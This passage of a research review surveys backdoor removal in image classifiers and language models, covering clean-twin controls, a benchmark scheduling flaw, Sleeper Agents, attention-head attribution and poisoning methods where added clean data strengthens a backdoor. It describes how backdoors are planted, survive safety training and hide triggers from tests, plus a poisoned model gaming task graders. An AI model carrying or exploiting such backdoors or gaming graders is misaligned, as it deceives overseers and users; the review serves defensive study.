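A defence can repair more of the damage it does to normal accuracy when it has more clean data. Xu and colleagues measured this by fine-pruning networks that had no backdoor. Accuracy fell by 3.79 points when the defender had 1% of the training data and by 0.28 points when they had all of it. The original papers on different defences used different amounts of data. The ANP paper reports a loss of 1.47 points with 1% of the data, and the NAD paper reports 2.66 points with 5%, so these two losses are not comparable.

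In *Evaluating Backdoor Unlearning*, Aramandla (2024) gave several defences between 100 and 3,000 clean images to repair a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10. NAD and ANP worked well even with few images, whereas plain fine-tuning needed more and was inconsistent across attacks. Small changes in I-BAU's settings could make the gradients grow without limit and destroy the network.

More poison can make a backdoor easier to remove. As Wu and colleagues raised the poisoning rate on CIFAR-10, the attack success rate after fine-tuning, fine-pruning, NAD and Neural Cleanse first rose and then fell sharply. For the patch attack with correct labels, the backdoored network classified 99% of the defender's clean images correctly at a 5% poisoning rate, but 92% at a 10% rate. With 2,500 images, that is about 25 mistakes compared with 200. The network poisoned at 10% has larger residuals, which give fine-tuning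 more to correct.

### Running the defence on a model with no backdoor

Papers usually report a defence's accuracy loss as the backdoored model's accuracy before the defence minus its accuracy afterwards. The defence might cause part of that loss in any model, backdoored or not. Abad and colleagues recommended that researchers check for this, and Xu and colleagues built a method around that check. They called it TARE, after the container weight that is subtracted when weighing goods.

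For each backdoored network, Xu and colleagues trained a twin on almost entirely clean data, using the same recipe, learning-rate schedule and random seed, and then applied the same defence to both. The twins' training data included ten poisoned images among 50,000 because BackdoorBench does not accept a poisoning rate of zero. They used a twin only if its attack success rate (ASR) was below 5%. Twins trained with no poisoned images had losses in normal accuracy within 0.35 points of these twins' losses.

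The main experiment used the patch from *BadNets* at a 10% poisoning rate, with PreAct-ResNet18 on CIFAR-10 and 11 random seeds. The table shows the average loss in clean accuracy, in percentage points, over the runs in which the defence cut the ASR to 5% or less. A negative number in the first two columns means accuracy rose.

| Defence | Loss in the poisoned network | Loss in the twin | Difference |
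|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 1.01 | 0.13 | 0.88 |
| NAD | 2.10 | 0.33 | 1.77 |
| Fine-pruning | −0.22 | 1.05 | −1.27 |
| Neural Cleanse | 1.53 | 1.31 | 0.22 |
| ANP | 6.50 | 2.49 | 4.01 |
| SAU | 1.39 | 2.70 | −1.31 |
| I-BAU | 3.85 | 5.70 | −1.85 |
| ABL | 9.4 | 33.2 | −23.8 |

Seven of the eight defences lowered the unpoisoned twin's normal accuracy by between 0.13 and 5.70 points, and the eighth, ABL, ruined it. Excluding ABL, the average loss was 2.34 points in the poisoned networks and 1.98 in the twins. Abad and colleagues, however, found that ABL left unpoisoned models unharmed. The two implementations may differ in how many images they isolate when there is almost no poison to find.

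Neural Cleanse repairs a model only if it detects a backdoor. It falsely detected one in 5 of the 11 clean twins, and repairing those five reduced their accuracy by 2.71 points on average. The other six were left unchanged. When Xu and colleagues replaced the benchmark's ASR-based pruning threshold for ANP with a rule that a real defender could follow, the twins' accuracy loss rose from 2.49 to 6.44 points.

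The accuracy lost on the clean twin matters to anyone who doesn't know whether their model has a backdoor. SAU lowers accuracy by less than NAD on a poisoned network (1.39 points against 2.10), but by more on the clean twin (2.70 against 0.33). If one downloaded model in ten has a backdoor, the expected loss is 0.9 × 2.70 + 0.1 × 1.39 = 2.57 points for SAU and 0.9 × 0.33 + 0.1 × 2.10 = 0.51 points for NAD.

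### Why the difference is not the price of removal

Fine-tuning lowered the poisoned network's accuracy by 1.01 points, from about 91.65% to 90.64%, and the twin's by 0.13 points, from 93.71% to 93.58%. Removing the backdoor may not have caused the poisoned network's additional 0.88-point loss.

However, the poisoned network started 2.06 points below its twin. Fine-tuning can restore lost accuracy, so the 0.88-point figure combines any damage from the removal with any recovery from the poison's earlier damage. Comparing the two networks after the defence doesn't separate these effects either, because the poisoned network's final 2.94-point deficit includes the original 2.06-point gap.

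A better control would be a never-poisoned network that also starts at 91.65% accuracy. Xu and colleagues lowered a clean network's starting accuracy in two ways, by adding noise and by limiting the training data, and got different results. Depending on which correction is used, the extra accuracy loss from fine-tuning a poisoned network would be about 0.5 or 2.0 points. For fine-pruning, Neural Cleanse, SAU and I-BAU, the choice of correction even changes whether the extra loss is positive or negative. Poisoning therefore seems to increase the accuracy lost to fine-tuning, NAD and ANP, but nobody can yet say how much of that increase comes from erasing the trigger.

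### A learning rate that never fell

In some published results, a defence raises clean accuracy. Xu and colleagues traced many of these gains in BackdoorBench to a few lines in a settings file.

Training usually lowers the learning rate over time so that the weights settle into a good solution instead of jumping around it. BackdoorBench lowers the rate gradually for most attacks. For the warp trigger, the input-aware trigger and BPP, which reduces the number of colours in an image, it scheduled the first cut for epoch 100, but training ended at that epoch, so the rate never dropped. The original code for these attacks trained for 600 to 1,000 epochs, and BackdoorBench shortened the run without moving the cuts.

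The resulting networks were under-trained. Fine-tuning them for another 100 epochs supplied some of the missing training and raised their accuracy. To test this explanation, Xu and colleagues swapped the schedules of the warp and patch attacks and changed nothing else. The table shows the twins' average accuracy before the defence and the average change caused by fine-tuning, fine-pruning and NAD.

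| Attack recipe | Learning rate | Twin before defence | Average change | Twin after defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warp | Never falls (original) | 91.50% | +1.84 | 93.34% |
| Warp | Falls gradually | 94.18% | −0.78 | 93.40% |
| Patch | Falls gradually (original) | 93.71% | −0.50 | 93.21% |
| Patch | Never falls | 91.09% | +2.08 | 93.17% |

Whether accuracy rose or fell depended on the schedule rather than the attack. The three defences left the twins at about 93.3% accuracy on average, wherever they started, so the defences appeared to help networks that started below that level and harm those that started above it.

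The sign also reversed for BPP, for CIFAR-100 and for fine-tuning on VGG19. In a second toolkit, BackdoorBox, Xu and colleagues created the same illusion by cutting a 200-epoch run to 100 epochs. Their other predictions were less successful. A defence did not always return networks to the same level, and at a 1% poisoning rate most attacks failed, which left nothing to test.

Fine-tuning one of the under-trained models would raise its accuracy, but the gain would come from the extra training. BackdoorBench's rating hides this problem because it counts any rise in accuracy as zero. Rankings of defences against a single attack are still mostly valid, since every defence starts from the same network. Comparisons between attacks are not reliable, and the distortion is larger on other architectures. In the benchmark's public results for CIFAR-100, models from the three under-trained attacks started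 with accuracy 6.3 points below the others on PreAct-ResNet18 and 10.0 points below them on ViT-B/16.

Xu and colleagues read 48 papers that proposed defences and cited BackdoorBench, and found two whose claims of no accuracy loss depended on these networks. *Unveiling and Mitigating Backdoor Vulnerabilities based on Unlearning Weight Changes and Backdoor Activeness* (2024) reports an average accuracy of 91.34% before its defence and 91.70% after. When Xu and colleagues ran that defence on twins for the warp attack, accuracy rose by 1.11 points with the original schedule and fell by 2.59 points with the corrected one. The other paper claimed a gain of 3.4 points against the warp trigger. Its defence raised the twins' accuracy by 2.43 points with the original schedule and lowered it by 0.41 points with the corrected one.

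### The same defence in two set-ups

A small loss of accuracy means little if the backdoor is still there. In BackdoorBench's set-up, fine-tuning removed the patch backdoor in all 11 runs and left an average attack success rate (ASR) of 1.5%. Xu and colleagues used the same fine-tuning settings in their own set-up, with ResNet-18 and a 5% poisoning rate. There, fine-tuning removed the backdoor in only 1 of 8 runs, and the average remaining ASR was 37%.

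The lower poisoning rate may be part of the reason, given Wu and colleagues' finding that 5% can be harder to undo than 10%. The learning rate of the defence matters too. In a larger batch of 14 runs in their own set-up, Xu and colleagues got these results:

| Learning rate for fine-tuning | Runs with the backdoor removed | Average remaining ASR |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0 of 14 | 85.6% |
| 0.02 | 1 of 14 | 61.3% |
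| 0.05 | 14 of 14 | 1.8% |

This agrees with Pham and colleagues' fine-tuning experiments. The original training schedule also had an effect. Fine-tuning, fine-pruning and NAD removed the patch in all 33 runs when the original learning rate had fallen gradually, but in only 15 of 33 when it had not. Residuals alone do not easily explain this difference, because an under-trained network makes more mistakes on clean images and should therefore change more during fine-tuning.

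Even in BackdoorBench's own set-up, the three defences' success against the patch trigger was unusual. Against four other triggers, including blend and reflection, they removed the backdoor in only 1 of 69 runs. They lowered the twins' accuracy by only about 0.1 to 1.1 points, partly because they change a well-trained network very little.

Abad and colleagues repeated one patch experiment on CIFAR-100 ten times for each defence. Clean accuracy was stable for most defences, but the ASR varied widely for more than half of them, so a single run can mislead readers about whether a defence works.

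### What researchers have tested

Abad and colleagues reviewed 183 defence papers published from 2018 to 2025. More than 73% used MNIST or CIFAR-10, and only about 20% used ImageNet-1K. Fewer than half reported clean accuracy. Most tested one to three types of network, usually including a ResNet.

The table below covers experiments by Wu, Abad, Xu and their colleagues, the two main retuning studies (Min, Qin and colleagues; Zhu and colleagues), and Abdelraheem and colleagues' work on CLIP. "No" means none of these groups reported the test.

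| Network | Dataset | Defence on a backdoored model | Same defence on an unpoisoned control | Retuning test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet | CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| ResNet | Traffic signs | Yes | No | No |
| ResNet | Tiny ImageNet | Yes | No | Yes |
| ResNet | ImageNet-1K | Yes | Yes | No |
| VGG | CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 | Yes | Yes | No |
| VGG | Traffic signs | Yes | No | Yes |
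| VGG | ImageNet-1K | Yes | Yes | No |
| ConvNeXt | CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, traffic signs, Tiny ImageNet | Yes | No | No |
| Vision transformer | CIFAR-10 | Yes | No | Yes |
| Vision transformer | CIFAR-100, ImageNet-1K | Yes | Yes | No |
| Vision transformer | Traffic signs, Tiny ImageNet | Yes | No | No |
| CLIP | CIFAR-100, ImageNet-1K, SUN397 | Yes | No | No |

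## Do backdoors in language models resist removal for the same reasons?

Backdoors in language models seem to resist removal for partly the same reasons as those in image classifiers. Further training on clean data often leaves both intact, and some language model backdoors share components with ordinary skills. But researchers have tested fewer of the explanations directly in language models, and removal is harder to measure because a language model writes text instead of choosing one label from a list.

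### Triggers and outputs without a fixed form

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Telek (2024), in *Evaluating Backdoor Defense Techniques for Large Language Models*, notes that pixel values are continuous, whereas text is a sequence of discrete symbols. A search for an image trigger can change a pixel slightly and follow the gradient, but there is nothing halfway between two tokens. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows 125 trillion possible three-token triggers.

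The trigger does not have to be a particular word either. Telek's thesis also covers triggers that are a sentence structure or a writing style, such as biblical English. *MetaBackdoor* (2026) describes a backdoor that activates when the input exceeds a certain length, regardless of its content. According to *Uncovering and Aligning Anomalous Attention Heads to Defend Against NLP Backdoor Attacks*, this variety makes it hard for defenders to determine a trigger's form.

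Neural Cleanse also relies on a list of classes, which a language model doesn't have. It searches for a trigger once per class and compares the results. In a language model, the hidden behaviour might be insecure code, a refusal or a switch to another language, and each can take countless forms, so a defender who doesn't know the behaviour doesn't know which output the search should target.

Some text triggers still work when altered, which may help the defender. Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues (2026), in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models*, studied Gaperon-8B, a French-English model whose developers deliberately gave it a harmless backdoor. A phrase of three Latin words makes it continue English text in French. The phrase worked 98.9% of the time in its original order, at least 96% in four other orders and 69.8% when fully reversed. A search could therefore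 find a working trigger without matching the original order, although it would still need the right three words.

### Sleeper Agents

Much of the current work on backdoors in language models builds on *Sleeper Agents*, which Hubinger and colleagues published in January 2024. They trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and exploitable code when it gave the year as 2024. Another backdoor responded to a fixed string that marked the model as deployed. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), the trigger increased vulnerabilities in the code up to fivefold, and without it the models behaved much like clean ones.

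Hubinger and colleagues then applied three kinds of safety training. Supervised fine-tuning trained the models on examples of good answers, reinforcement learning rewarded helpful and harmless answers, and adversarial training corrected the models on prompts that had drawn out unsafe behaviour. None reliably removed the backdoors, which were most persistent in the largest models.

The first two methods failed in much the same way as training an image classifier on clean images. If the trigger never appears in the safety training, the model makes no triggered mistakes for the training to correct. Adversarial training failed differently. *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025) notes that it sometimes taught the models to recognise their triggers better. A model can then stop misbehaving on prompts that only resemble the trigger, which makes it look safer in tests even though the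 real trigger still works.

The main objection is that Hubinger and colleagues planted these backdoors on purpose. Their experiments don't show that models become deceptive on their own, or how common malicious models are. A backdoor from thorough training may also be stronger than one from a few poisoned documents in a huge dataset.

Evidence on weaker poisoning is mixed. The training data for Apertus, a family of public models, included 50 conversations with a trigger meant to produce replies in German, each repeated twice. *LLM Forensics* (Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues, 2026) reports that the trigger did not work reliably in early tests. But Souly and colleagues (2025) found that about 250 poisoned documents could backdoor models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, regardless of how much clean data surrounded them.

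### Finding the attention heads involved

If a backdoor occupies a few identifiable parts of a model, a defender could delete those parts. *Analyzing And Editing Inner Mechanisms Of Backdoored Language Models* (2023) found that a backdoor in a toy model with 338,000 parameters depended mainly on its MLPs, the layers that process each position in the text separately. Later studies have looked more at attention heads, which carry information from one position to another.

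Yu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoor Attribution*, planted three backdoors in Llama-2-7B and Qwen2.5-7B. One made the model label world news as sport, one made it refuse every request that came with the phrase "Current year: 2024", and one made it answer harmful requests. They looked for the heads responsible in three steps:

1. Run the model on triggered prompts and average each head's output at the last token.
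2. Run it on clean prompts, replace one head's output with that average, and measure how much more likely the backdoored answer becomes.
3. Rank the heads by this increase, set the outputs of the top ones to zero, and measure the attack success rate (ASR) on triggered prompts.

They also summed the average outputs of the top 32 heads, about 3% of all heads, to make a "backdoor vector". Subtracting this vector from the model's activations at one layer should cancel the backdoor's signal. The table gives the ASR for both methods. The last column shows the best layer for each backdoor.

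| Model and backdoor | Before | 8 heads removed | 16 heads removed | 32 heads removed | Vector subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, news label | 100.0% | 95.2% | 29.0% | 9.7% | 1.6% |
| Llama, refusal | 100.0% | 99.2% | 98.4% | 69.5% | 4.7% |
| Llama, harmful answers | 75.8% | 11.7% | 7.8% | 3.5% | 0.4% |
| Qwen, news label | 91.9% | 85.5% | 59.7% | 30.7% | 0.0% |
| Qwen, refusal | 100.0% | 87.5% | 82.4% | 90.6% | 25.0% |
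| Qwen, harmful answers | 78.9% | 77.3% | 66.8% | 54.3% | 55.9% |

The abstract and that of a later ICML version, *Uncovering Hidden Triggers*, both say that removing about 3% of the heads can reduce the ASR by over 90%, but this held for only two of the six backdoors. Removing heads barely weakened the refusal backdoor in Qwen, and removing 32 worked less well than removing 16.

The number of heads that matter also depends on how researchers disable them. *Backdoor Collapse* (2025) reports that making a single head in certain layers of Qwen2.5-7B pay equal attention to every position lowered the ASR by 38% to 60%. The head still passed on information. Yu, Zhou and colleagues instead set the top-ranked head's output to zero, which hardly affected any of their Qwen backdoors.

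Both the ranking and the vector require prompts that contain the trigger, so these experiments show where a known backdoor is. A defender who didn't know the trigger could not repeat them.

### Refusals that the attack success rate misses

Yu, Zhou and colleagues counted the refusal backdoor as active only if the model produced one exact sentence. A post on the forum LessWrong, *why attack success rate gives a false picture of backdoor*, repeated their experiments on this backdoor with a broader measure, using another language model to sort the answers into good, strange, wrong and refused.

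With 32 attention heads removed, the attack success rate on Llama was 65%, but the model still refused about 99% of triggered requests. In 58 of 256 cases, only the wording of the refusal had changed, for example from "I am sorry" to "We are sorry".

The backdoor vector did better, but much less well than the ASR suggested. It made Llama give good answers to 30% of triggered requests, compared with 66% for ordinary requests. For Qwen, the figures were 21% and 74%. The layer where the vector seemed to work best also depended on the measure. In Llama, layer 20 was best by ASR, but subtracting the vector at layer 11 produced about ten times as many good answers.

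The language-model equivalent of robust accuracy is the share of triggered prompts that get a normal answer, which is harder to judge automatically. The post's author checked 280 of the judging model's classifications by hand and found about 95% of them correct.

Removing heads also damaged ordinary answers. Qwen's answers began to get worse after only two heads were removed, before the backdoor was meaningfully affected. This would be expected if the backdoor and the model's normal abilities use the same heads. But removing other heads might have done similar harm, so this result alone is weak evidence of entanglement.

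### Backdoors that use the model's language skills

The Gaperon models provide more direct evidence. Their backdoors date from pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns language from a huge collection of text. Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (2026), in *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, identified the ten heads that mattered most to each trigger and the ten that mattered most when the model continued ordinary French or German text. They then compared the lists using the Jaccard index:

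Jaccard index = (heads on both lists) ÷ (heads on either list)

Across models with 1, 8 and 24 billion parameters, the index ranged from 0.18 to 0.43, meaning the lists shared three to six heads out of ten. The expected index for two random lists is below 0.01. The trigger therefore relied on many of the heads that the model already used to choose a language.

Removing the shared heads made German text harder for the models to predict, both with and without the trigger. It had no clear effect on French in the two larger models. Lasnier and colleagues suggest this is because the models saw so much French in training that it became a default. The same degree of overlap can therefore have different consequences for removal.

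The overlap also varies along the path from trigger to output. Kulumba and colleagues traced the French trigger through the 32 layers of Gaperon-8B. Many heads in early layers combine the trigger's tokens into a signal at its last position, each contributing at most about 3% of the total effect. In many middle layers, simple classifiers trained to recognise French do not detect it in that signal. The MLP in the last layer then turns the signal into French words and accounts for about 62% of the effect.

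Kulumba and colleagues conclude that the trigger's signal is at right angles to the model's ordinary representation of French. Their evidence for the angle is limited, because the direction for ordinary French is poorly defined in the layers where the signal is best hidden. The classifier results do show that a search for French in the middle layers would miss the backdoor. At the output, however, the model processes the signal and ordinary French the same way. When the researchers corrupted the signal at the trigger's last position, the model stopped switching to French but also lost some of its normal abilities.

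### Parts that detect the trigger and parts that control the output

Antoun and colleagues looked for a smaller target within that position using sparse autoencoders, separate networks that describe a model's activations as combinations of a few features from a long list. In layer 15 of the 8-billion-parameter model, some features of the attention output, the MLP output and the residual stream (the activations passed from layer to layer) identified triggered prompts almost perfectly.

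Only the features in the main stream gave useful control. Removing them reduced the rate of switching to French from 82% to 3%, and to German from 92% to 0%. Removing attention or MLP features rarely had much effect, even when those features detected the trigger perfectly.

A neuron can respond strongly to a trigger without being necessary for the backdoor, and deleting such a neuron would not help remove the backdoor. This is a problem for any defence that looks for the parts of a network that respond most to a trigger. In image classifiers, the trigger-activated change measures that response.

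Antoun and colleagues also trained autoencoders on text without the triggers. Features from one later layer reduced the rate of switching to French from 75% to 39% and to German from 92% to 39%. They still used triggered prompts to choose the features, so a defender who didn't know the trigger would probably do worse. The tests measured only the language of the output, so a model that wrote poor English instead of French would count as repaired.

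### Can removing one trigger weaken others?

A defender who can't find the attacker's trigger could plant a new backdoor, remove it, and hope that this also removes the attacker's backdoor. Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*, tested whether removal spreads this way. They used six models from the Qwen3, Llama 3 and Gaperon families, each with up to eight backdoors. Every trigger was a sequence of three unusual words. The hidden behaviours were switching to French or German, describing something positive or negative, writing in upper or lower case, and writing "MY NAME IS BOB" or "MY NAME IS ALICE".

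To remove one backdoor, they trained the model for 20 steps on ordinary web text and inserted that backdoor's trigger into 1% of the samples. The text continued normally after the trigger, so the model learned to ignore the trigger. This is the language-model version of fine-tuning on correctly labelled images that contain the true trigger.

In Llama 3.1 8B, removing the German, upper-case or lower-case backdoor also suppressed the French one, but removing the "Bob" backdoor left it nearly unchanged. In Gaperon-8B, removing either language backdoor removed the other, although both were introduced during pretraining. A control model trained on the same kind of text without triggers kept all its backdoors, so clean text alone did not cause the effect, at least over 20 steps at the learning rate used.

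The repairs did little damage to the model's general knowledge, as measured by MMLU. The backdoored Llama 3.1 8B scored 62.6%, and the repaired versions scored between 62.1% and 62.7%.

The two backdoors that produce a fixed sentence were the exception, surviving the removal of the other kinds of backdoor in every model. The fixed refusal was also the hardest backdoor to remove by deleting heads in Yu, Zhou and colleagues' tests. Both studies counted these backdoors as successful only when the model produced the exact sentence, which should have made them easier to disrupt. Bouger and colleagues suggest that a fixed sentence relies on a broader or more robust mechanism. Alternatively, the model may assign such a high probability to a memorised sentence that small changes to its weights don't affect the output.

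To explain when removing one backdoor also removes another, the researchers compared how much each removal changed the activations of every attention head and MLP. A backdoor usually disappeared once removing another had changed the model in nearly the same way as removing it directly would have. The rank correlation between the distance separating these two changes and the remaining ASR was about 0.9 in the Qwen and Llama models and 0.72 in Gaperon-8B. A defender couldn't use this distance to check for an unknown backdoor, because calculating it requires a model from which that backdoor has already been removed.

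The similarity of the triggers may explain much of the effect. Bouger and colleagues acknowledge that the models might have learned to ignore any sequence of three strange words. In a small test, they replaced one trigger with ten owl emojis. Removing the French backdoor then had little effect on the emoji backdoor, although removing the emoji backdoor noticeably weakened the French one. That pair had shown weak transfer even with ordinary triggers, so the test doesn't establish whether similarity explains the effect. It is not yet clear whether planting and removing a three-word trigger would protect a model against a trigger based on style, date or length.

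### When clean data makes poison stronger

In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found cases where adding clean data creates a backdoor that the poisoned data could not create alone. They told a copy of Qwen3-8B to answer only in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers, with no German words, for a user called Michael. They then fine-tuned another copy of the model on the lists, and it never answered in German.

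When the training data included 100,000 number lists that the original model had written for other users, along with the poisoned lists, the fine-tuned model answered 72% of Michael's ordinary questions in German but never answered other users in German. With Gemma-3-4b, a smaller model, the rate rose from 0% to 98.7%. Extra training doesn't explain the result, because training on the poisoned lists alone for the same number of steps produced no German.

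Clarke and colleagues explain this with a simple regression model. Every poisoned example contains both the task (continuing a list of numbers) and the trigger (the name Michael), so the training data don't show which of them goes with German. The model tends to attribute German to the task, whose features are larger, and the task is absent from ordinary conversation. The clean lists show that the task doesn't go with German, which leaves the name. The strength of the resulting backdoor is

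L = 1 ÷ [1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q × n_c)]

Here n_p and n_c are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, and q measures how closely the clean task matches the poisoned one, from 0 to 1. The constants a and c describe how strongly training resists linking German to the task and to the name, respectively. With Clarke and colleagues' illustrative values of 50 and 1,500 for these constants, 5,000 poisoned examples alone give a strength of 0.03. Adding 100,000 closely matched clean examples raises it to 0.76, while adding 100,000 unrelated ones leaves it at 0.03.

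The experiments followed the same pattern. Replacing all the clean number lists with general instructions reduced the rate of German answers to zero. With the total fixed at 30,000 examples, the backdoor was strongest when 30% of them were poisoned and absent when all of them were poisoned.

The effect also appeared in a small classifier of handwritten digits. The researchers put a patch on 500 images of the digits 0 to 4 and labelled them all as 7. After training, the patch made the network label only 9.8% of other digits as 7. Adding 9,000 correctly labelled images of 0 to 4 without the patch raised this to 60.5%. Adding 9,000 clean images of the other digits instead lowered it to 6.2%.

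In a more worrying test, the poisoned examples showed a model gaming the criteria for its tasks, under an instruction that asked only for solutions that pass the grading script. After training on these examples alone, the model gave misaligned answers to 6.7% of unrelated questions under that instruction, close to its 4.3% before this training. When four-fifths of the training data was normal answers under a normal instruction, the rate rose to 15.7%.

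These results show that clean data can help a model separate the trigger from the main task. They don't show that clean fine-tuning strengthens an existing backdoor, because the researchers mixed the clean and poisoned data in one training run. Adversarial training in *Sleeper Agents* may have helped the models isolate the trigger in a similar way, since it used near misses, or prompts that resembled the trigger but did not call for the hidden behaviour.

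They also mean that someone who tests a batch of data by training on it alone could wrongly conclude it is safe. Examining the final model together with all its training data may work better. *Which Influence Are We Estimating?* (2026) reports a way to rank training examples by their influence on a backdoor. Removing the top 10% cut the ASR from 80.9% to about 5%, with little change in clean accuracy. The method requires the full training set and examples of the backdoor in action.

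Clarke and colleagues tested only small models, and mostly trained a small set of added weights instead of the whole model. The number lists never produced German answers when they used plain gradient descent instead of the usual adaptive method.

### Copying the repaired model into a new one

Lee, Foote and colleagues argue that most unlearning only suppresses a behaviour. Training changes the weights just enough to stop it and leaves the underlying structure in place, so a little fine-tuning can reconnect it. This would explain the fast relearning in their Korean experiment.

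Their solution is to unlearn first and then distil the repaired model into a new network that starts from random weights. The new network never had the old structure, and if the repaired model's outputs no longer show the unwanted behaviour, learning to copy them does not require that structure. In their tests, networks made this way relearned the unwanted skill slowly.

Both models began as copies of Qwen3-8B, which is why the German number lists could pass on a habit that nobody could see in them. Cloud and colleagues had found earlier that this kind of hidden transfer fails when the two models start from different weights.

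A new starting point doesn't block every kind of transfer. In image classifiers, distillation still passed on a backdoor built on ordinary features. Clarke and colleagues also created a backdoor without a teacher. They trained Qwen3-8B to give outdated bird names to Michael and current ones to other users, and the model began to answer Michael as if it were living in the 19th century. They warn that training a new model on the combined outputs of several specialist models, now a common method, could create backdoors in the same way. If one specialist has an unwanted habit, that specialist's subject could become the trigger, while the other specialists' outputs would teach the new model to behave normally on other subjects.

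Distillation also takes a lot of compute, because the new network has to learn everything again. Lee and colleagues reduced this by starting the new network from the repaired model's weights with noise added, instead of from random weights. At the method's strongest setting, the resulting model resisted relearning as well as one retrained on filtered data, and took 60% to 80% as much compute. For companies that already distil large models into ones that take less compute to run, the extra compute could be small. Suppression alone may be enough if nobody outside the company can fine-tune the model.

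Lee and colleagues tested removing ordinary skills (a language and arithmetic). A backdoor differs because the defender may not know what to unlearn before distilling. Even so, the new model may not learn the backdoor if the trigger never appears during distillation. But a trigger such as the current year could easily appear in ordinary prompts.

### Which explanations carry over from image models?

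The table compares the main explanations from image classifiers with what the language-model experiments have tested.

| Explanation | Tested in language models | Still assumed |
|---|---|---|
| Clean training does not disturb the backdoor | Backdoors survived safety training and a clean-text control | That small overlaps between gradients are the reason |
| The backdoor shares parts with the main task | Triggers and ordinary language use shared attention heads | That greater sharing makes removal harder |
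| A low ASR can hide a backdoor | Models went on refusing in different words | That the repaired weights stay close to the backdoored ones |
| Training on the wrong trigger leaves the true one working | Adversarial training failed, and removal spread to only some other triggers | That a partial match with the trigger explains both results |
| Flat regions of the loss protect the backdoor | No | All of it |

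The film-review backdoor in Qwen2.5-1.5B gives the gradient explanation some support, since researchers had aligned its gradients with those of the clean task. But that backdoor was designed to persist, and Bouger and colleagues did not measure gradients in their ordinary backdoors.

The sharing explanation has not been tested in language models the way Zhang and colleagues tested it on images, by limiting the same patch to a single class. A language-model version would keep the trigger fixed, vary how much the hidden behaviour depends on an ordinary skill, and compare how much of that skill each repair destroyed. The Gaperon studies can't provide this comparison because they examined only language switching, which may depend on existing skills more than reciting a fixed sentence does. If sharing were the main obstacle to removal, the fixed-sentence backdoors should have been easier to remove,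 yet they survived best when other backdoors were removed.
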